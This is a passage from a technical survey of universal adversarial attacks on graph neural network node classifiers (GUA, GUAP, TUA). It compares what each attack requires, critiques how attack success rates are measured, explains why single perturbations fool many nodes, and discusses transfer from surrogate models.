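where $f_{v,c}$ is the probability that the GCN gives to label $c$ after the link. The score is negative while another label is ahead and zero once $v$ gets the target class. TUA looks for the features that solve

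$$\max_{X_{fake}}\sum_{v\in V_T}\mathcal{F}(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|E\|_0+\|X_{fake}\|_0\le\Delta,$$

where $\|E\|_0$ counts the links between fake nodes and anchors, $\|X_{fake}\|_0$ counts the features that are set to 1, and $\Delta$ is the budget.

TUA searches greedily, differentiating the sum with respect to every feature of every fake node (8,598 entries for six fake nodes on Cora). It sets the entry with the largest gradient to 1, skipping any that are already 1, and repeats this 25 times. The six fake papers end up with 25 words between them, or about four each. A helper node that is already classified as the target class has a constant score of zero, so it no longer affects which word TUA adds next.

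The five-node row 1–2–3–4–5 can show the principle. Let node 5 be the anchor, so B is the target class, and link a fake node to it. Suppose topic B has several typical words, that each counts 1 towards a node's B feature, and that nodes 3, 4 and 5 have one such word each. The attacker links either node 1 or node 2 to the anchor:

| B words on the fake node | Scores (A, B) of node 1 when attacked | Scores (A, B) of node 2 when attacked |
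|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.53, 0.46 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.64 |

Linking to the anchor isn't enough to change either label, but two words on the fake node change both.

Dai and colleagues tested TUA on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a larger citation network of 19,717 papers. They drew the anchors at random from each of the 16 classes in turn and used 20 helper nodes. With three anchors and six fake nodes, the average success rate was 83%, though it depended heavily on the target class. Averaging their results in the same way gives 53% for one anchor, 74% for two and 87% for four. The number of fake nodes grows with the number of anchors, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributes.

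No experiment tests the anchors without fake nodes. The nearest comparison is a baseline from the GUA paper. Zang and colleagues used eight random existing nodes of a single class as anchors on Cora and changed 63% of labels. TUA averages 84% on Cora with three anchors. The test sets differ because only TUA's excludes victims that already belong to the target class, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the fake nodes help.

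The attack needs few helper nodes. Dai and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the success rate rose with each increase, though less from 15 to 20. They recomputed the features ten times for each set of three anchors, using a different random set of 20 helper nodes each time. The standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points across the classes, so it matters little which helper nodes the attacker picks.

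It is less clear what these rates measure. Dai and colleagues aim for a chosen class but define a success as a test node that the GCN misclassifies, which would include any wrong label. Their numbers don't fit that definition, because a GCN mislabels about 30% of Citeseer's test nodes before any attack, yet one of TUA's success rates there is 17.1%. They may have counted only victims that received the target class, or victims whose label changed. Every anchor belongs to the target class, so most changed labels probably change to that class and the two counts should be close, but only the first would measure a targeted attack. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network by Using Fake Nodes* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2022) is a journal version of the work.

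GUAP trains the fake nodes' links and sets their features at random. Swapping one random set of features for another doesn't affect the attack, but GUAP's ablations leave open whether features matter when the attacker chooses them. TUA fixes the links and trains the features, so if the fake nodes do help TUA, chosen features can matter a good deal.

### What the attacker must know and control

The table compares what the three attacks need on Cora, at the settings described above and in the previous section:

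| | GUA | GUAP | TUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Weights of a trained GCN | Weights of a trained GCN | Weights of a trained GCN |
| Knowledge of the graph | All of it | All of it | The surroundings of the anchors and 20 helper nodes |
| Existing nodes under control | About 8, chosen by the search | None | 3 from the target class |
| New nodes | None | 29 | 6 |
| Links made beforehand | None | Trained links from the patch to existing nodes | 6, from fake nodes to anchors |
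| Links changed per victim | About 8 flipped | 29 flipped | 3 added |
| Wrong label | Not chosen | Not chosen | Chosen in advance |

GUA may pick its anchors anywhere in the graph, and the attacker must then gain control of them. With TUA, an attacker who already controls three accounts of the right class can start from those, which Dai and colleagues present as its main practical advantage. TUA may also require less knowledge of the graph. A two-layer GCN reaches only two steps, so Dai and colleagues compute the gradients on a small subgraph around each helper node. An attacker who knows the degrees of the nodes at the subgraph's boundary could probably do the same without seeing the rest of the network, though TUA still requires the model's gradients.

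GUAP doesn't take over any accounts, but its patch nodes need links to existing nodes before the first attack. On a social network, many real users must therefore accept requests from new accounts. Zang and colleagues limited the length of each patch node's vector of links to 10, because this gave the highest success rate "regardless of the density of patch edges". By the same arithmetic as for GUA's anchors, that limit allows a patch node almost 400 links, in a graph where the average paper has four. They say that an attacker could lower the limit until the patch's density looks normal, though the attack would then succeed less often.

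In a citation network, an attacker using GUAP could write 29 new papers and choose what they cite, instead of altering other people's papers as GUA requires. This works because a GCN ignores the direction of a citation. The attacker would still have to revise the new papers' reference lists for each new victim, which is possible for a preprint but much harder for a journal article.

All three attacks assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the model. An attacker without the model's weights could train a surrogate GCN and reuse the resulting pattern. GUAP's pattern transfers well to some models and poorly to others. Recent injection attacks that work on one victim at a time need less access. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), the attacker has no access to weights, gradients or training data, and adds one node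 per victim, guided by a limited number of queries to the model.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) also relies on queries. It chooses each new node's links from the victim's neighbourhood, then tunes the node's features by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. This attack doesn't need the model's weights, but it has to search again for every new victim. GUAP doesn't need new queries for each victim because it draws its features at random and uses the same patch everywhere.

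## How is universality measured, and what do the scores hide?

GUA and TUA both score about 84% on Cora, but the scores aren't comparable because only TUA's test leaves out nodes of the target class. If Zang and colleagues had left out nodes of the class that GUA pushes its victims into, GUA's score would have been 96.5%.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the set $T$ of tested victims:

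$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}[\text{the attack on node } i \text{ succeeds}].$$

Write $\ell_i$ for the model's label for node $i$ in the clean graph, $\ell'_i$ for its label after the attack, $y_i$ for the true label and $c$ for a label that the attacker chose in advance. Success can then mean at least three things:

| Condition | Meaning | Where it appears | ASR on Cora if the attacker does nothing |
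|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell'_i\neq\ell_i$ | The label changes | GUA and GUAP | 0% |
| $\ell'_i\neq y_i$ | The final label is wrong | TUA's stated definition | 18.6% |
| $\ell'_i=c$ | The final label is the chosen one | TUA's stated aim | The share of $T$ that already has label $c$ |

The 18.6% is the GCN's error rate on Cora before any attack.

The first two conditions can also give different results for nodes that the model already misclassifies. If an attack moves such a node to its true label, this counts as a success under GUA's formula, although the attack has corrected an error. Pol.Blogs has only two labels, so changing the predicted label of a misclassified blog always corrects it. GUA changes 43.06% of predicted labels there, and the GCN misclassifies 5.7% of blogs before the attack. After the attack, 37.4% of blogs are misclassified if the changed labels include all of those errors,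 and 48.8% if they include none.

A test that uses only correctly labelled victims avoids the problem, because any change then produces a wrong label. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) tests this way but also retrains the model on the altered graph, and retraining can change labels by itself. When its random baseline changed a single link, GraphSAGE, another common GNN, mislabelled 19% of victims on Cora and 30% on Citeseer. A GCN mislabelled only 2% under the same baseline. One random link is unlikely to do so much damage, so part of the GraphSAGE rate probably comes from retraining, which could be measured by retraining the model on the unaltered graph.

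GOttack is also universal only in a weak sense. It shortlists nodes in similar positions near the periphery of the graph, then picks the best link from the shortlist separately for each victim. This makes it an instance-specific attack by the quantifier test, and its success rates don't measure how well a fixed pattern would work.

### Which nodes the average covers

On Cora, GUA's anchors usually share one class, and 99.9% of its successful attacks move the victim into that class. With a radius of 4, GUA changes no labels inside the anchor class and 96.5% of labels outside it. The overall rate is 84.21%, so about 127 of the 1,000 test nodes must belong to the anchor class. The same attack can then have any of these scores (the node counts are rounded):

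| Definition of the score | Nodes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes, all test nodes | 842 of 1,000 | 84.2% |
| Label changes, anchor class left out | 842 of 873 | 96.5% |
| Final label is the anchor class, all test nodes | 969 of 1,000 | 96.9% |
| Final label is the anchor class, anchor class left out | 841 of 873 | 96.4% |

This may explain an apparent discrepancy in the GUA paper. Zang and colleagues write that 96% of Cora's test nodes "are misclassified to class 6" when all the anchors belong to that class, yet GUA's average success rate on Cora levels off at 89.91%. The 96% probably includes nodes that the GCN had classified as class 6 before the attack.

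A universal attack should also be tested on nodes that the attacker didn't use to compute the pattern. GUA's published success rates come from unseen nodes, but Zang's group doesn't report the final rate on the training nodes, so it isn't clear how much the rate drops on unseen ones. Instance-specific attacks don't need this test because they compute a separate perturbation for each target node.

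An average can also hide large differences between classes. Dai and colleagues report an average of 83% for three anchors, but the rates for individual target classes range from 54.6% for one in Cora to 99.6% for one in Citeseer. An attacker who needs a particular label may do much better or worse than the average.

### Links, nodes and side effects

Let $S_i$ be the set of nodes whose links to victim $i$ the attacker changes. Two measures of cost are

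$$L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}|S_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad N=\Bigl|\bigcup_{i\in T}S_i\Bigr|.$$

$L$ is the average number of links changed per victim, and $N$ is the number of distinct nodes involved across all victims. For GUA every $S_i$ is the same set of anchors, so both are about 8 on Cora. FGA can have the same $L$ but a far larger $N$, which was 1,406 on Cora in Zang's comparison. $N$ can also undercount the nodes an attack controls. TUA changes three links per victim but controls nine nodes, because it also uses six fake nodes two steps from the victim.

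The average Chen and colleagues report for FGA is slightly different, because it counts only the links needed to attack a node successfully. An instance-specific attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, while GUA flips every anchor link even if the first would have been enough. In Alom and colleagues' tests on Cora, one link chosen by FGA was enough for 32% of victims.

The same number of link changes can be large for one node and small for another. Alom's group compares five changes to a node with two links with five changes to a node with 2,000. Reporting the budget as a multiple of the victim's degree would show this difference.

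Zang and colleagues measure GUAP's side effects by the change in prediction accuracy, which is a net figure. If one node changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though two labels have changed. On Pol.Blogs, accuracy rose by 0.36 points under GUAP, a net gain of about four correct labels among 1,101 test nodes. The share of other nodes whose labels change would measure the side effects more directly.

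It is also unclear whether this accuracy includes the victim. Each node counts for 0.1 points of accuracy on Cora's test set, so the victim alone could account for most of GUAP's 0.11-point drop there, but only a small part of FGA's 0.66-point drop.

### The gap at equal links per victim

Zang's group ran FGA and Nettack with GUA's average number of anchors, rounded up, as the number of changes per victim:

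| | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per victim | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| GUA | 84.21% | 77.07% | 43.06% |
| FGA | 89.70% | 84.82% | 57.67% |
| FGA's lead over GUA (points) | 5.49 | 7.75 | 14.61 |
| Nettack | 86.09% | 77.06% | 76.91% |
| Nettack's lead over GUA (points) | 1.88 | −0.01 | 33.85 |

On the citation networks, GUA, which reuses one set of anchors, comes within eight points of FGA and roughly matches Nettack. Nettack's lead on Cora is less than two standard errors of GUA's average over ten runs, so it may be noise. On Pol.Blogs, both instance-specific attacks do much better than GUA.

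GUA fails on about 158 of Cora's 1,000 test nodes, and about 127 of those are in the anchor class, meaning they already have the label GUA pushes victims towards. An instance-specific attacker can push those nodes towards a different label. If the anchor class were left out, FGA's lead might shrink or disappear, but the published results don't give FGA's rate by class.

### What perfect attacks would score

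Let $s_i(S)$ be 1 if flipping victim $i$'s links to the nodes in $S$ succeeds, and 0 if it fails. If every set has at most $b$ nodes, $s_i(S)\le\max_{S'}s_i(S')$ for every victim. Averaging over the victims puts the best universal score on the left and the best instance-specific score on the right:

$$\max_{|S|\le b}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}s_i(S)\ \le\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\max_{|S|\le b}s_i(S).$$

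The difference between the two sides is the true price of universality. It can be zero but never negative.

In the five-node row from the first section, a universal attack changes fewer labels than instance-specific edits do. Anchors 4 and 5 changed the labels of nodes 1 and 2 but not node 3. An attacker who can treat node 3 separately only has to delete its link to node 4, which gives node 3 scores of 0.51 for topic A and 0.42 for topic B. With up to two links edited per victim, instance-specific edits therefore change all three labels. None of the ten possible pairs of anchors changes more than two, so the universal attack loses one victim in three.

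On a real graph nobody knows either side of the inequality, because there are too many sets to try. Published attacks take shortcuts and may fall short of the best score, so

$$\text{published gap}=\text{price}-\text{instance-specific shortfall}+\text{universal shortfall}.$$

An instance-specific attack can fall far short of the best one. In the table above, Nettack beats FGA by 19 points on Pol.Blogs but trails it by nearly eight on Citeseer, although only Nettack is allowed to edit features. Alom's group found a similar spread on Pol.Blogs with a budget of one link. Against a GCN, FGA fooled 31% of victims and PRBCD, another gradient-based attack, fooled 42%. Against GraphSAGE, FGA fooled 22% and PRBCD only 8%, so neither can be relied on to approximate the best attack.

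Feature attacks have the same problem. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) call the exact worst-case feature attack intractable and describe existing methods, including Nettack, as gradient-based heuristics or greedy procedures. They solve a simplified version of the problem exactly, and their attack beat Nettack in all 20 targeted comparisons on Cora and Citeseer. Because the attack doesn't change links, these results can't be used to correct the gaps in the table, but they are further evidence that Nettack isn't optimal.

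GUA's results put an upper limit on how much an attacker's success rate drops when using one universal perturbation instead of a separate one for each node. In one run, GUA found eight anchors that changed 86.6% of Cora's test labels. The best instance-specific attack can't exceed 100%, so the drop at eight links is at most 13.4 points on those nodes. The results don't set a lower limit, because a better universal attack than GUA may exist.

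### How a universal attack could beat an instance-specific one

In the GUAP paper, FGA beats GUAP by 3.5 points on Cora and 7.9 on Citeseer. But on Pol.Blogs, with 45 patch nodes, GUAP changes 51.10% of labels and FGA changes 42.74%. The inequality implies that an optimal instance-specific attacker with the same permitted changes would do at least as well as GUAP.

Zang and colleagues let FGA change only links to the patch. They don't make clear whether FGA started with the links that GUAP had trained. If it did, it could have reproduced GUAP's attack by flipping the victim's links to all 45 patch nodes, so its 8-point deficit would be due to a weak search. If it started with an unlinked patch, GUAP had an advantage from links made beforehand, which don't count towards the changes per victim.

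The restriction to the patch probably lowered FGA's scores in either case. In the GUA paper, FGA could link a victim to any node in the graph and scored 57.67% on Pol.Blogs with only 27 links, more than GUAP scored with 45 patch nodes. GUAP's win is therefore poor evidence that an attack on dense graphs loses no effectiveness by reusing a pattern, and FGA's leads on the other two graphs aren't exact measures of that loss either.

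The researchers could strengthen the baseline by trying the universal pattern on each victim first and running FGA only if the pattern fails. This combined attack is instance-specific, and it can never score below the universal attack if both are allowed the same changes. If the researchers kept the outcome for each node, they could get the same result without a new experiment by counting the victims that the universal pattern, FGA or both fool.

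### What a complete report would state

A reader needs the following to compare one universal attack with another:

- **Success condition:** whether the label must change, be wrong or match a chosen class, and what the score is with no attack. If the model is retrained, the no-attack score should come from a retrained model too.
- **Victims:** how the researchers picked them, whether they include nodes already in the target class, and separate rates for each class and for training and unseen nodes.
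- **Cost:** links changed per victim, both as a number and relative to the victim's degree, along with every node the attacker controls and every link made before the first attack.
- **Side effects:** how many other nodes change label, with the victim left out of the count.
- **Baseline:** the best of several instance-specific attacks limited to the same changes, with the universal pattern among the edits they try.
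- **Spread:** the result of every run, since an attacker who computes one pattern gets one run and not the average.

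## Which nodes does one perturbation fool, and why?

GUA needs only 140 training nodes to find anchors that work on most of Cora's 1,000 test nodes. Most of the roughly 158 test nodes that keep their label (about 127) already had the anchors' label. Zang and colleagues also found that the nodes GUA fooled had 4.29 links on average, compared with 7.08 for the nodes it didn't fool.

Zang's group takes the difference in links as a sign that anchors easily dominate a small neighbourhood. That is plausible, but the two averages are weak evidence for it. New links to the anchors' class could only reinforce the label of those 127 nodes, which leaves about 31 that kept a different label. If the 127 had as many links as the fooled nodes, the other 31 would need 18 or 19 links each to bring the combined average up to 7.08. Nodes in the anchors' class may also have more links than other nodes, and the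 published averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much of a node's signal the anchors supply

Suppose a model replaces each node's features with the plain average of its own features and its neighbours'. A node with $d$ links averages $d+1$ sets of features. After an attack links it to $k$ new anchors, it averages $d+k+1$ sets, and the anchors' share is

$$\frac{k}{d+k+1}.$$

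Eight anchors supply 62% of the average at a node with four links, 50% at a node with seven, and 29% at a node with nineteen.

A GCN uses a weighted average instead. The victim's own degree appears in every weight and cancels out, so the anchors' share after one round is

$$\frac{\sum_{a\in S}1/\sqrt{\tilde d_a}}{\sum_{j\in N}1/\sqrt{\tilde d_j}},$$

where $S$ is the set of anchors and $N$ contains the victim and all its neighbours after the attack. If all these nodes have the same degree, this equals the plain share. It is larger if the anchors have fewer links than the other nodes. For node 1 of the five-node row, both formulas put the anchors' share at one half.

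The table compares the plain share at a node of average degree with GUA's success rate. The rows with 29, 33 and 45 anchors come from the GUAP paper, in which Zang and colleagues gave GUA as many anchors as GUAP had patch nodes.

| Graph | Average links per node | Anchors | Anchors' share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 4.4 | 47% | 75.60% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 7.9 | 62% | 84.21% |
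| Cora | 3.9 | 29 | 86% | 86.48% |
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 3.3 | 46% | 63.67% |
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 7.7 | 67% | 77.07% |
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 33 | 90% | 82.23% |
| Pol.Blogs | 27.4 | 10 | 26% | 30.84% |
| Pol.Blogs | 27.4 | 26.6 | 48% | 43.06% |
| Pol.Blogs | 27.4 | 45 | 61% | 48.36% |

(The GUA paper says that a Cora node has two neighbours on average, but that is the number of links divided by the number of nodes. Every link has two ends, so the average is 3.9.)

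On each graph, success rises with the anchors' share and then levels off. On Cora, the rate rises only two points between 8 and 29 anchors because few nodes are left to fool. If all the anchors belong to one class and no node leaves that class, the success rate can't exceed the proportion of nodes outside it. That proportion was about 87% in the runs with 7.9 anchors. GUA's highest average on Cora, 89.91%, is slightly higher, so the runs behind that average probably used anchors from a smaller class.

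The formula also fits an experiment in which Zang and colleagues removed anchors at random from sets of eight. The success rate was still quite high with half of them gone, then fell faster as more were removed. By the formula, the anchors' share at an average Cora node is 62% with all eight present, 45% with four, and zero with none.

### Why the anchors need to agree

Anchors can make up a large share of the average at a node and still fail to change its label if their features carry little information. GUAP's 29 patch nodes would make up 86% of the average at a typical Cora node, but without links of their own they changed only 28% of labels. Their features were probably almost all zero, so they diluted the victim's signal without favoring any other label.

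The plain average can take this into account. Let $b$ be the average amount by which the victim and its old neighbours favour the victim's label over the anchors' class. Let $a$ be the average amount by which each anchor favours its own class over the victim's label. The anchors' class then overtakes the old label if

$$k\,a>(d+1)\,b.$$

An attacker can satisfy this condition by using more anchors, choosing victims with fewer links, or choosing anchors that represent their class more strongly. Random anchors do badly because they rarely satisfy it. Eight random papers on Cora are spread over seven topics, so a victim gains only about one new neighbour from each topic, while a typical victim and its old neighbours total about five nodes that mostly share a topic.

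Zang and colleagues compared GUA with four simpler ways to pick about the same number of anchors:

| Anchors | What the attacker needs to know | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | Nothing | 22.00% | 26.58% | 17.58% |
| Random nodes from the 10% with the most links | Degrees | 26.68% | 51.74% | 17.28% |
| Random nodes from one class | Labels | 62.64% | 54.47% | 32.45% |
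| The most confidently classified nodes of one class | The model's predicted probabilities | 79.64% | 73.45% | 36.09% |
| GUA | The model's gradients | 84.21% | 77.07% | 43.06% |

Most of GUA's success rate can be reached without optimisation. On Cora, taking all the anchors from one class adds 41 points to the success rate of random anchors, and picking the most confidently classified nodes of that class adds another 17. GUA's search adds less than five points more. Using the confident nodes as anchors gives about 95% of GUA's success rate on Cora and Citeseer, and 84% on Pol.Blogs. An attacker who can see the model's predicted probabilities but not its weights could therefore do nearly as well as GUA on the citation networks.

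GUA's search mostly arrives at the same rule. Its anchors nearly always share a class, although the algorithm doesn't require it. This probably explains why 140 training nodes are enough, since the search has to find a class and some strong examples of it, and these depend very little on the individual victims. TUA starts with anchors from one class and needs only 20 helper nodes.

Two of the baseline results don't fully fit this explanation. Well-connected anchors do almost twice as well as random ones on Citeseer, even though a GCN gives less weight to a link from a node that has many other links. Perhaps Citeseer's best-connected papers are concentrated in a few topics, but the GUA paper doesn't test this.

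The other puzzle is that even a thousand random anchors changed fewer than 40% of labels on Cora, which a plain average can't explain. In a plain average, the anchors would supply more than 99% of every victim's signal, in roughly the same mixture each time, so almost all victims should get the same label. Only about 30% of Cora's papers belong to its largest topic, so at most about that share would already have that label, and the success rate would be well above 40%.

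### Some target classes attract more nodes than others

TUA gives every victim the same number of new links whichever class the attacker chooses, so the anchors' share doesn't depend on the target class. The success rate still varies widely. Dai and colleagues ran 640 attacks, or ten for each combination of target class and number of anchors. These are the averages for the hardest and easiest target class in each graph:

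| Graph | Hardest class, 1 anchor | Hardest class, 3 anchors | Easiest class, 1 anchor | Easiest class, 3 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 12.5% | 54.6% | 70.2% | 95.1% |
| Citeseer | 17.1% | 57.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Pubmed | 59.7% | 85.5% | 89.6% | 97.6% |

The test excludes nodes that already belong to the target class, so the size of that class can't directly lower the score, and the strength $a$ must differ between classes instead. At an average Citeseer node, one anchor supplies only 21% of the plain average, so to change the label it must favour its class almost four times as strongly as each of the node's original signals favours the old label. For one Citeseer class, a single anchor with two fake nodes changed the label at 98.3% of the tested nodes.

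Dai and colleagues don't explain the differences. The easiest classes resemble the "dominant labels" that classifiers assign to most images altered by a universal perturbation, and perhaps a GCN also assigns some labels on weaker evidence than others. The anchors' degrees could matter too, since the anchors are chosen at random from their class and a GCN gives more weight to anchors with few links.

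### A dense graph with only two labels

Density explains part of GUA's weakness on Pol.Blogs, where 26.6 anchors supply only 48% of an average blog's signal. Zhu's Facebook results fit the same pattern, since 20 anchors supply 31% of an average user's signal and changed 27% of labels.

But density can't be the whole explanation. With 45 anchors, the share on Pol.Blogs rises to 61%, about the same as with eight anchors on Cora, yet the success rate is only 48%, compared with 84% on Cora.

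The number of labels may account for the rest. GUA's anchors on Pol.Blogs all belong to one class, and the graph has only two. If the anchors could only pull blogs into the anchors' class, and the classes were about equal in size, they could change not much more than half the labels. GUA's rate levels off at 52.31%. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) describes the same limit for a linear classifier with two balanced classes. Adding one fixed vector to every input can fool only half of them, because it pushes the other half further from the boundary. Nettack, which can push each blog toward the opposite class, changed 77% of labels.

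Another result in the GUA paper suggests that this limit isn't strict. Zang and colleagues report how far the attack lowered the entropy of the class distribution, which is highest when all labels are equally common and zero when every node has the same one. Entropy fell by 1.66 on Cora, which fits a collapse of nearly all predicted labels into one class, but by only 0.07 on Pol.Blogs. If the two Pol.Blogs labels were equally common at first and 43% of blogs had all moved into the anchors' class, entropy would have fallen by 0.44. A drop of 0.07 fits about 31% of blogs moving into that class and 12% moving out.

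Flipping can move a blog out of the anchors' class because it deletes links as well as adding them. A blog that already links to 20 of 27 anchors loses those 20 neighbours and gains only seven. Many blogs in a dense network could already link to most of the anchors, but Cora papers typically have too few links for this to be common.

### The explanation for images

Universal perturbations on images are much smaller relative to the input than GUA's perturbations on graphs. In the original image experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation's length to 2,000, which is about 4% of the average image's length of about 50,000. GUA's anchors supply more than half of a typical Cora node's signal. Because GUA replaces most of a node's neighbourhood, its success on most nodes is much less surprising than the success of such a small change on most images.

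Moosavi-Dezfooli's group attributes the image result to the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. For each image, they computed the shortest change that moves it across the boundary. These changes pointed in related directions, so most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. On the network CaffeNet, a random vector of length 2,000 fooled 10% of images, and a random vector from this subspace fooled 38%. The universal perturbation they computed fooled 85%.

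Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) compare two models of the decision boundary. In one, the boundary is flat near each image, and the shortest changes that cross it lie in $m$ dimensions. They prove that a single perturbation of size about $\sqrt{m}$ then works for most images, if each image can be moved either forwards or backwards along it. Random noise needs a size of about $\sqrt{D}$ for images with $D$ pixel values. But $m$ is too large in deep networks for this model to explain how small the perturbations are.

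Their other model adds curvature: along certain directions, the boundary bends towards many different images, so a shorter step crosses it. The researchers found these directions for LeNet, a small network, from 100 training images. Random vectors drawn from them fooled nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to fool about as many.

An attacker on images also needs little optimisation after finding the right directions, but finding them requires analysing the trained boundary. On a graph, the attacker gets much of the same advantage from the labels alone. The GCN averages the anchors' features into those of any victim they are linked to, and it has learned to rely on neighbours' features because linked nodes usually share a class (homophily). The flat-boundary model fits a simplified graph network fairly well, because in a linear classifier with seven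 labels the relevant directions span only six dimensions, and adding neighbours of one class moves different victims in roughly the same direction. These papers don't measure whether curvature also helps anchors fool a GCN.

Another explanation for images is closer to the one for graphs. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compares a network's scores for a perturbed image with its scores for the original image and for the perturbation alone. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, the perturbed image's scores correlate strongly with the perturbation's but only weakly with the original image's. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations "contain dominant features, and images behave like noise to them". Anchors work similarly when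 their features outweigh those of the victim's old neighbourhood.

### Whether the node's true label also changes

An attack that supplies most of a node's neighbours may also change the node's true label, if that label depends on who the node is linked to. A model that gives the node a new label could then be right. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore count an altered graph as adversarial only if the model labels the node correctly before the attack, the correct label stays the same after it, and the model's label changes. GUA's success rate measures only how often the model's label changes.

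On a real graph, researchers usually can't calculate whether the correct label has changed. Gosch and colleagues generate artificial graphs in which they can. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q=0.15\%$ if they don't, which matches the average numbers of same-class and different-class links on Cora. The features come from two overlapping bell curves, and a parameter $K$ sets the distance between them. The researchers then add a node, link it to nodes of the other class, and calculate which class is now more likely given all the data:

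| | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 92.6% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Best possible accuracy from features and links | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Nodes whose most likely class changes after 1 new link | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| After 3 new links | 46.8% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| After as many new links as the node had, plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 24.8% | 9.1% |

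GUA's eight links exceed even the largest of these budgets at an average Cora node. The artificial graphs make it possible to estimate what eight links would do. If a node has $s$ links to its own class and $t$ to the other, the log-odds in favour of its own class are approximately

$$F+(s-t)\ln\frac{p}{q},$$

where $F$ is the evidence from its features, with mean $K^2/2$ and standard deviation $K$. An average node has $s=3.15$ and $t=0.75$. Eight new links to the other class make the second term about $-8.0$, so the most likely class changes whenever $F$ is below 8.0. That happens almost always at $K=1$, about 88% of the time at $K=3$, 50% at $K=4$ and 19% at $K=5$. (For the budget in the table's last row, the same approximation gives 57%, 23% and 7% at the three higher values of $K$, fairly close to the measured rates.)

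By this standard, many of GUA's successes could be reasonable responses to a changed graph. The number depends on how informative the features are. Cora has seven classes, and its features only record which words a paper contains, so it has no exact equivalent of $K$.

The best reply to this objection is that a link is often only evidence for a label, not part of its meaning. A paper on genetic algorithms is still about genetic algorithms if someone adds eight citations to papers on neural networks, and a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after it makes payments to eight honest ones. Gosch's reference classifier treats every link as if it had formed naturally. This is a mistake when an attacker has added links, because those links reflect the attacker's choices rather than the node's class. The objection is stronger when the label describes the links themselves, as community membership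 does, because someone who becomes close to eight members of another group may really have joined it.

The artificial graphs also help interpret the baselines. In these graphs, a link to any member of a given class has the same effect on a node's most likely class. If Cora works similarly, random anchors from one class should change the correct label as often as GUA's anchors from the same class. The 22-point gap between their success rates would then come from how the GCN responds to the particular anchors. The gap would measure extra errors if the nodes' correct labels had stayed the same, but if the labels had changed, GUA's anchors would be making the GCN's prediction reflect the change more often.

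GNNs sometimes keep a label even after the graph has changed enough to justify a new one, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. On the artificial graphs with $K=0.5$, it accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness. They also tested a GCN on Cora-ML, a related citation network, by linking each victim paper to the papers in one other class with the most similar features. The median paper that started with one link kept its label through more than ten such additions, although ten new neighbours would make up 83% of a plain average over the paper and its neighbours. Because the new neighbours resembled the victim, each provided only weak evidence for its own class, unlike the confidently classified papers that make good anchors.

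## Does a perturbation built on one model fool other models?

An attacker who can't see the target model's weights has to compute a universal pattern on another model and hope it carries over. On Cora, GUA's anchors carry over to three other models with little or no loss, while GUAP's patch loses more than half of its success rate on two models that sample nodes. Dai's group tested TUA only on a GCN.

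### From surrogate to target

A surrogate is a model that the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the hidden target. For a universal attack, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the graph, the node features and some labels.
2. Train a GCN on them as the surrogate.
3. Run GUA or GUAP on the surrogate to get a pattern.
4. Flip a victim's links according to the pattern, and let the target model label the victim.

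The attacker repeats only the last step for each new victim. If $f$ is the surrogate, $h$ the target and $p_f$ the pattern computed on $f$, the success rate after transfer is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{f\to h}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat l_h(g(A,i,p_f),X,i)\neq\hat l_h(A,X,i)\right].$$

Both labels come from the target model, so a node doesn't count as a success just because the two models disagreed about it from the start.

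The pattern has to carry over both to victims that the attacker didn't use in step 3 and to a model that the attacker didn't train. In the published tests, the surrogate and the target work on the same graph, so the results don't show how well the attack would do if the attacker saw only part of the network or had different labels.

### Anchors found on a GCN

Zang and colleagues computed GUA's anchors on a GCN and used them against three other models. These are the average success rates on Cora:

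| Model that labels the victims | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCN | 84.21% |
| GAT | 85.15% |
| DeepWalk | 85.80% |
| node2vec | 80.84% |

The rates for GAT and DeepWalk are slightly higher than the GCN's, but the GCN average has a standard error of more than one point, so the differences mean little. The anchors did worse on Pol.Blogs, as they did on the GCN.

The graph attention network (GAT) is the closest relative of the GCN in this table. A GCN sets a neighbour's weight from the degrees of the two nodes, whereas a GAT computes a score $w_{ij}$ from their features and turns the scores into weights:

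$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in N_i}e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

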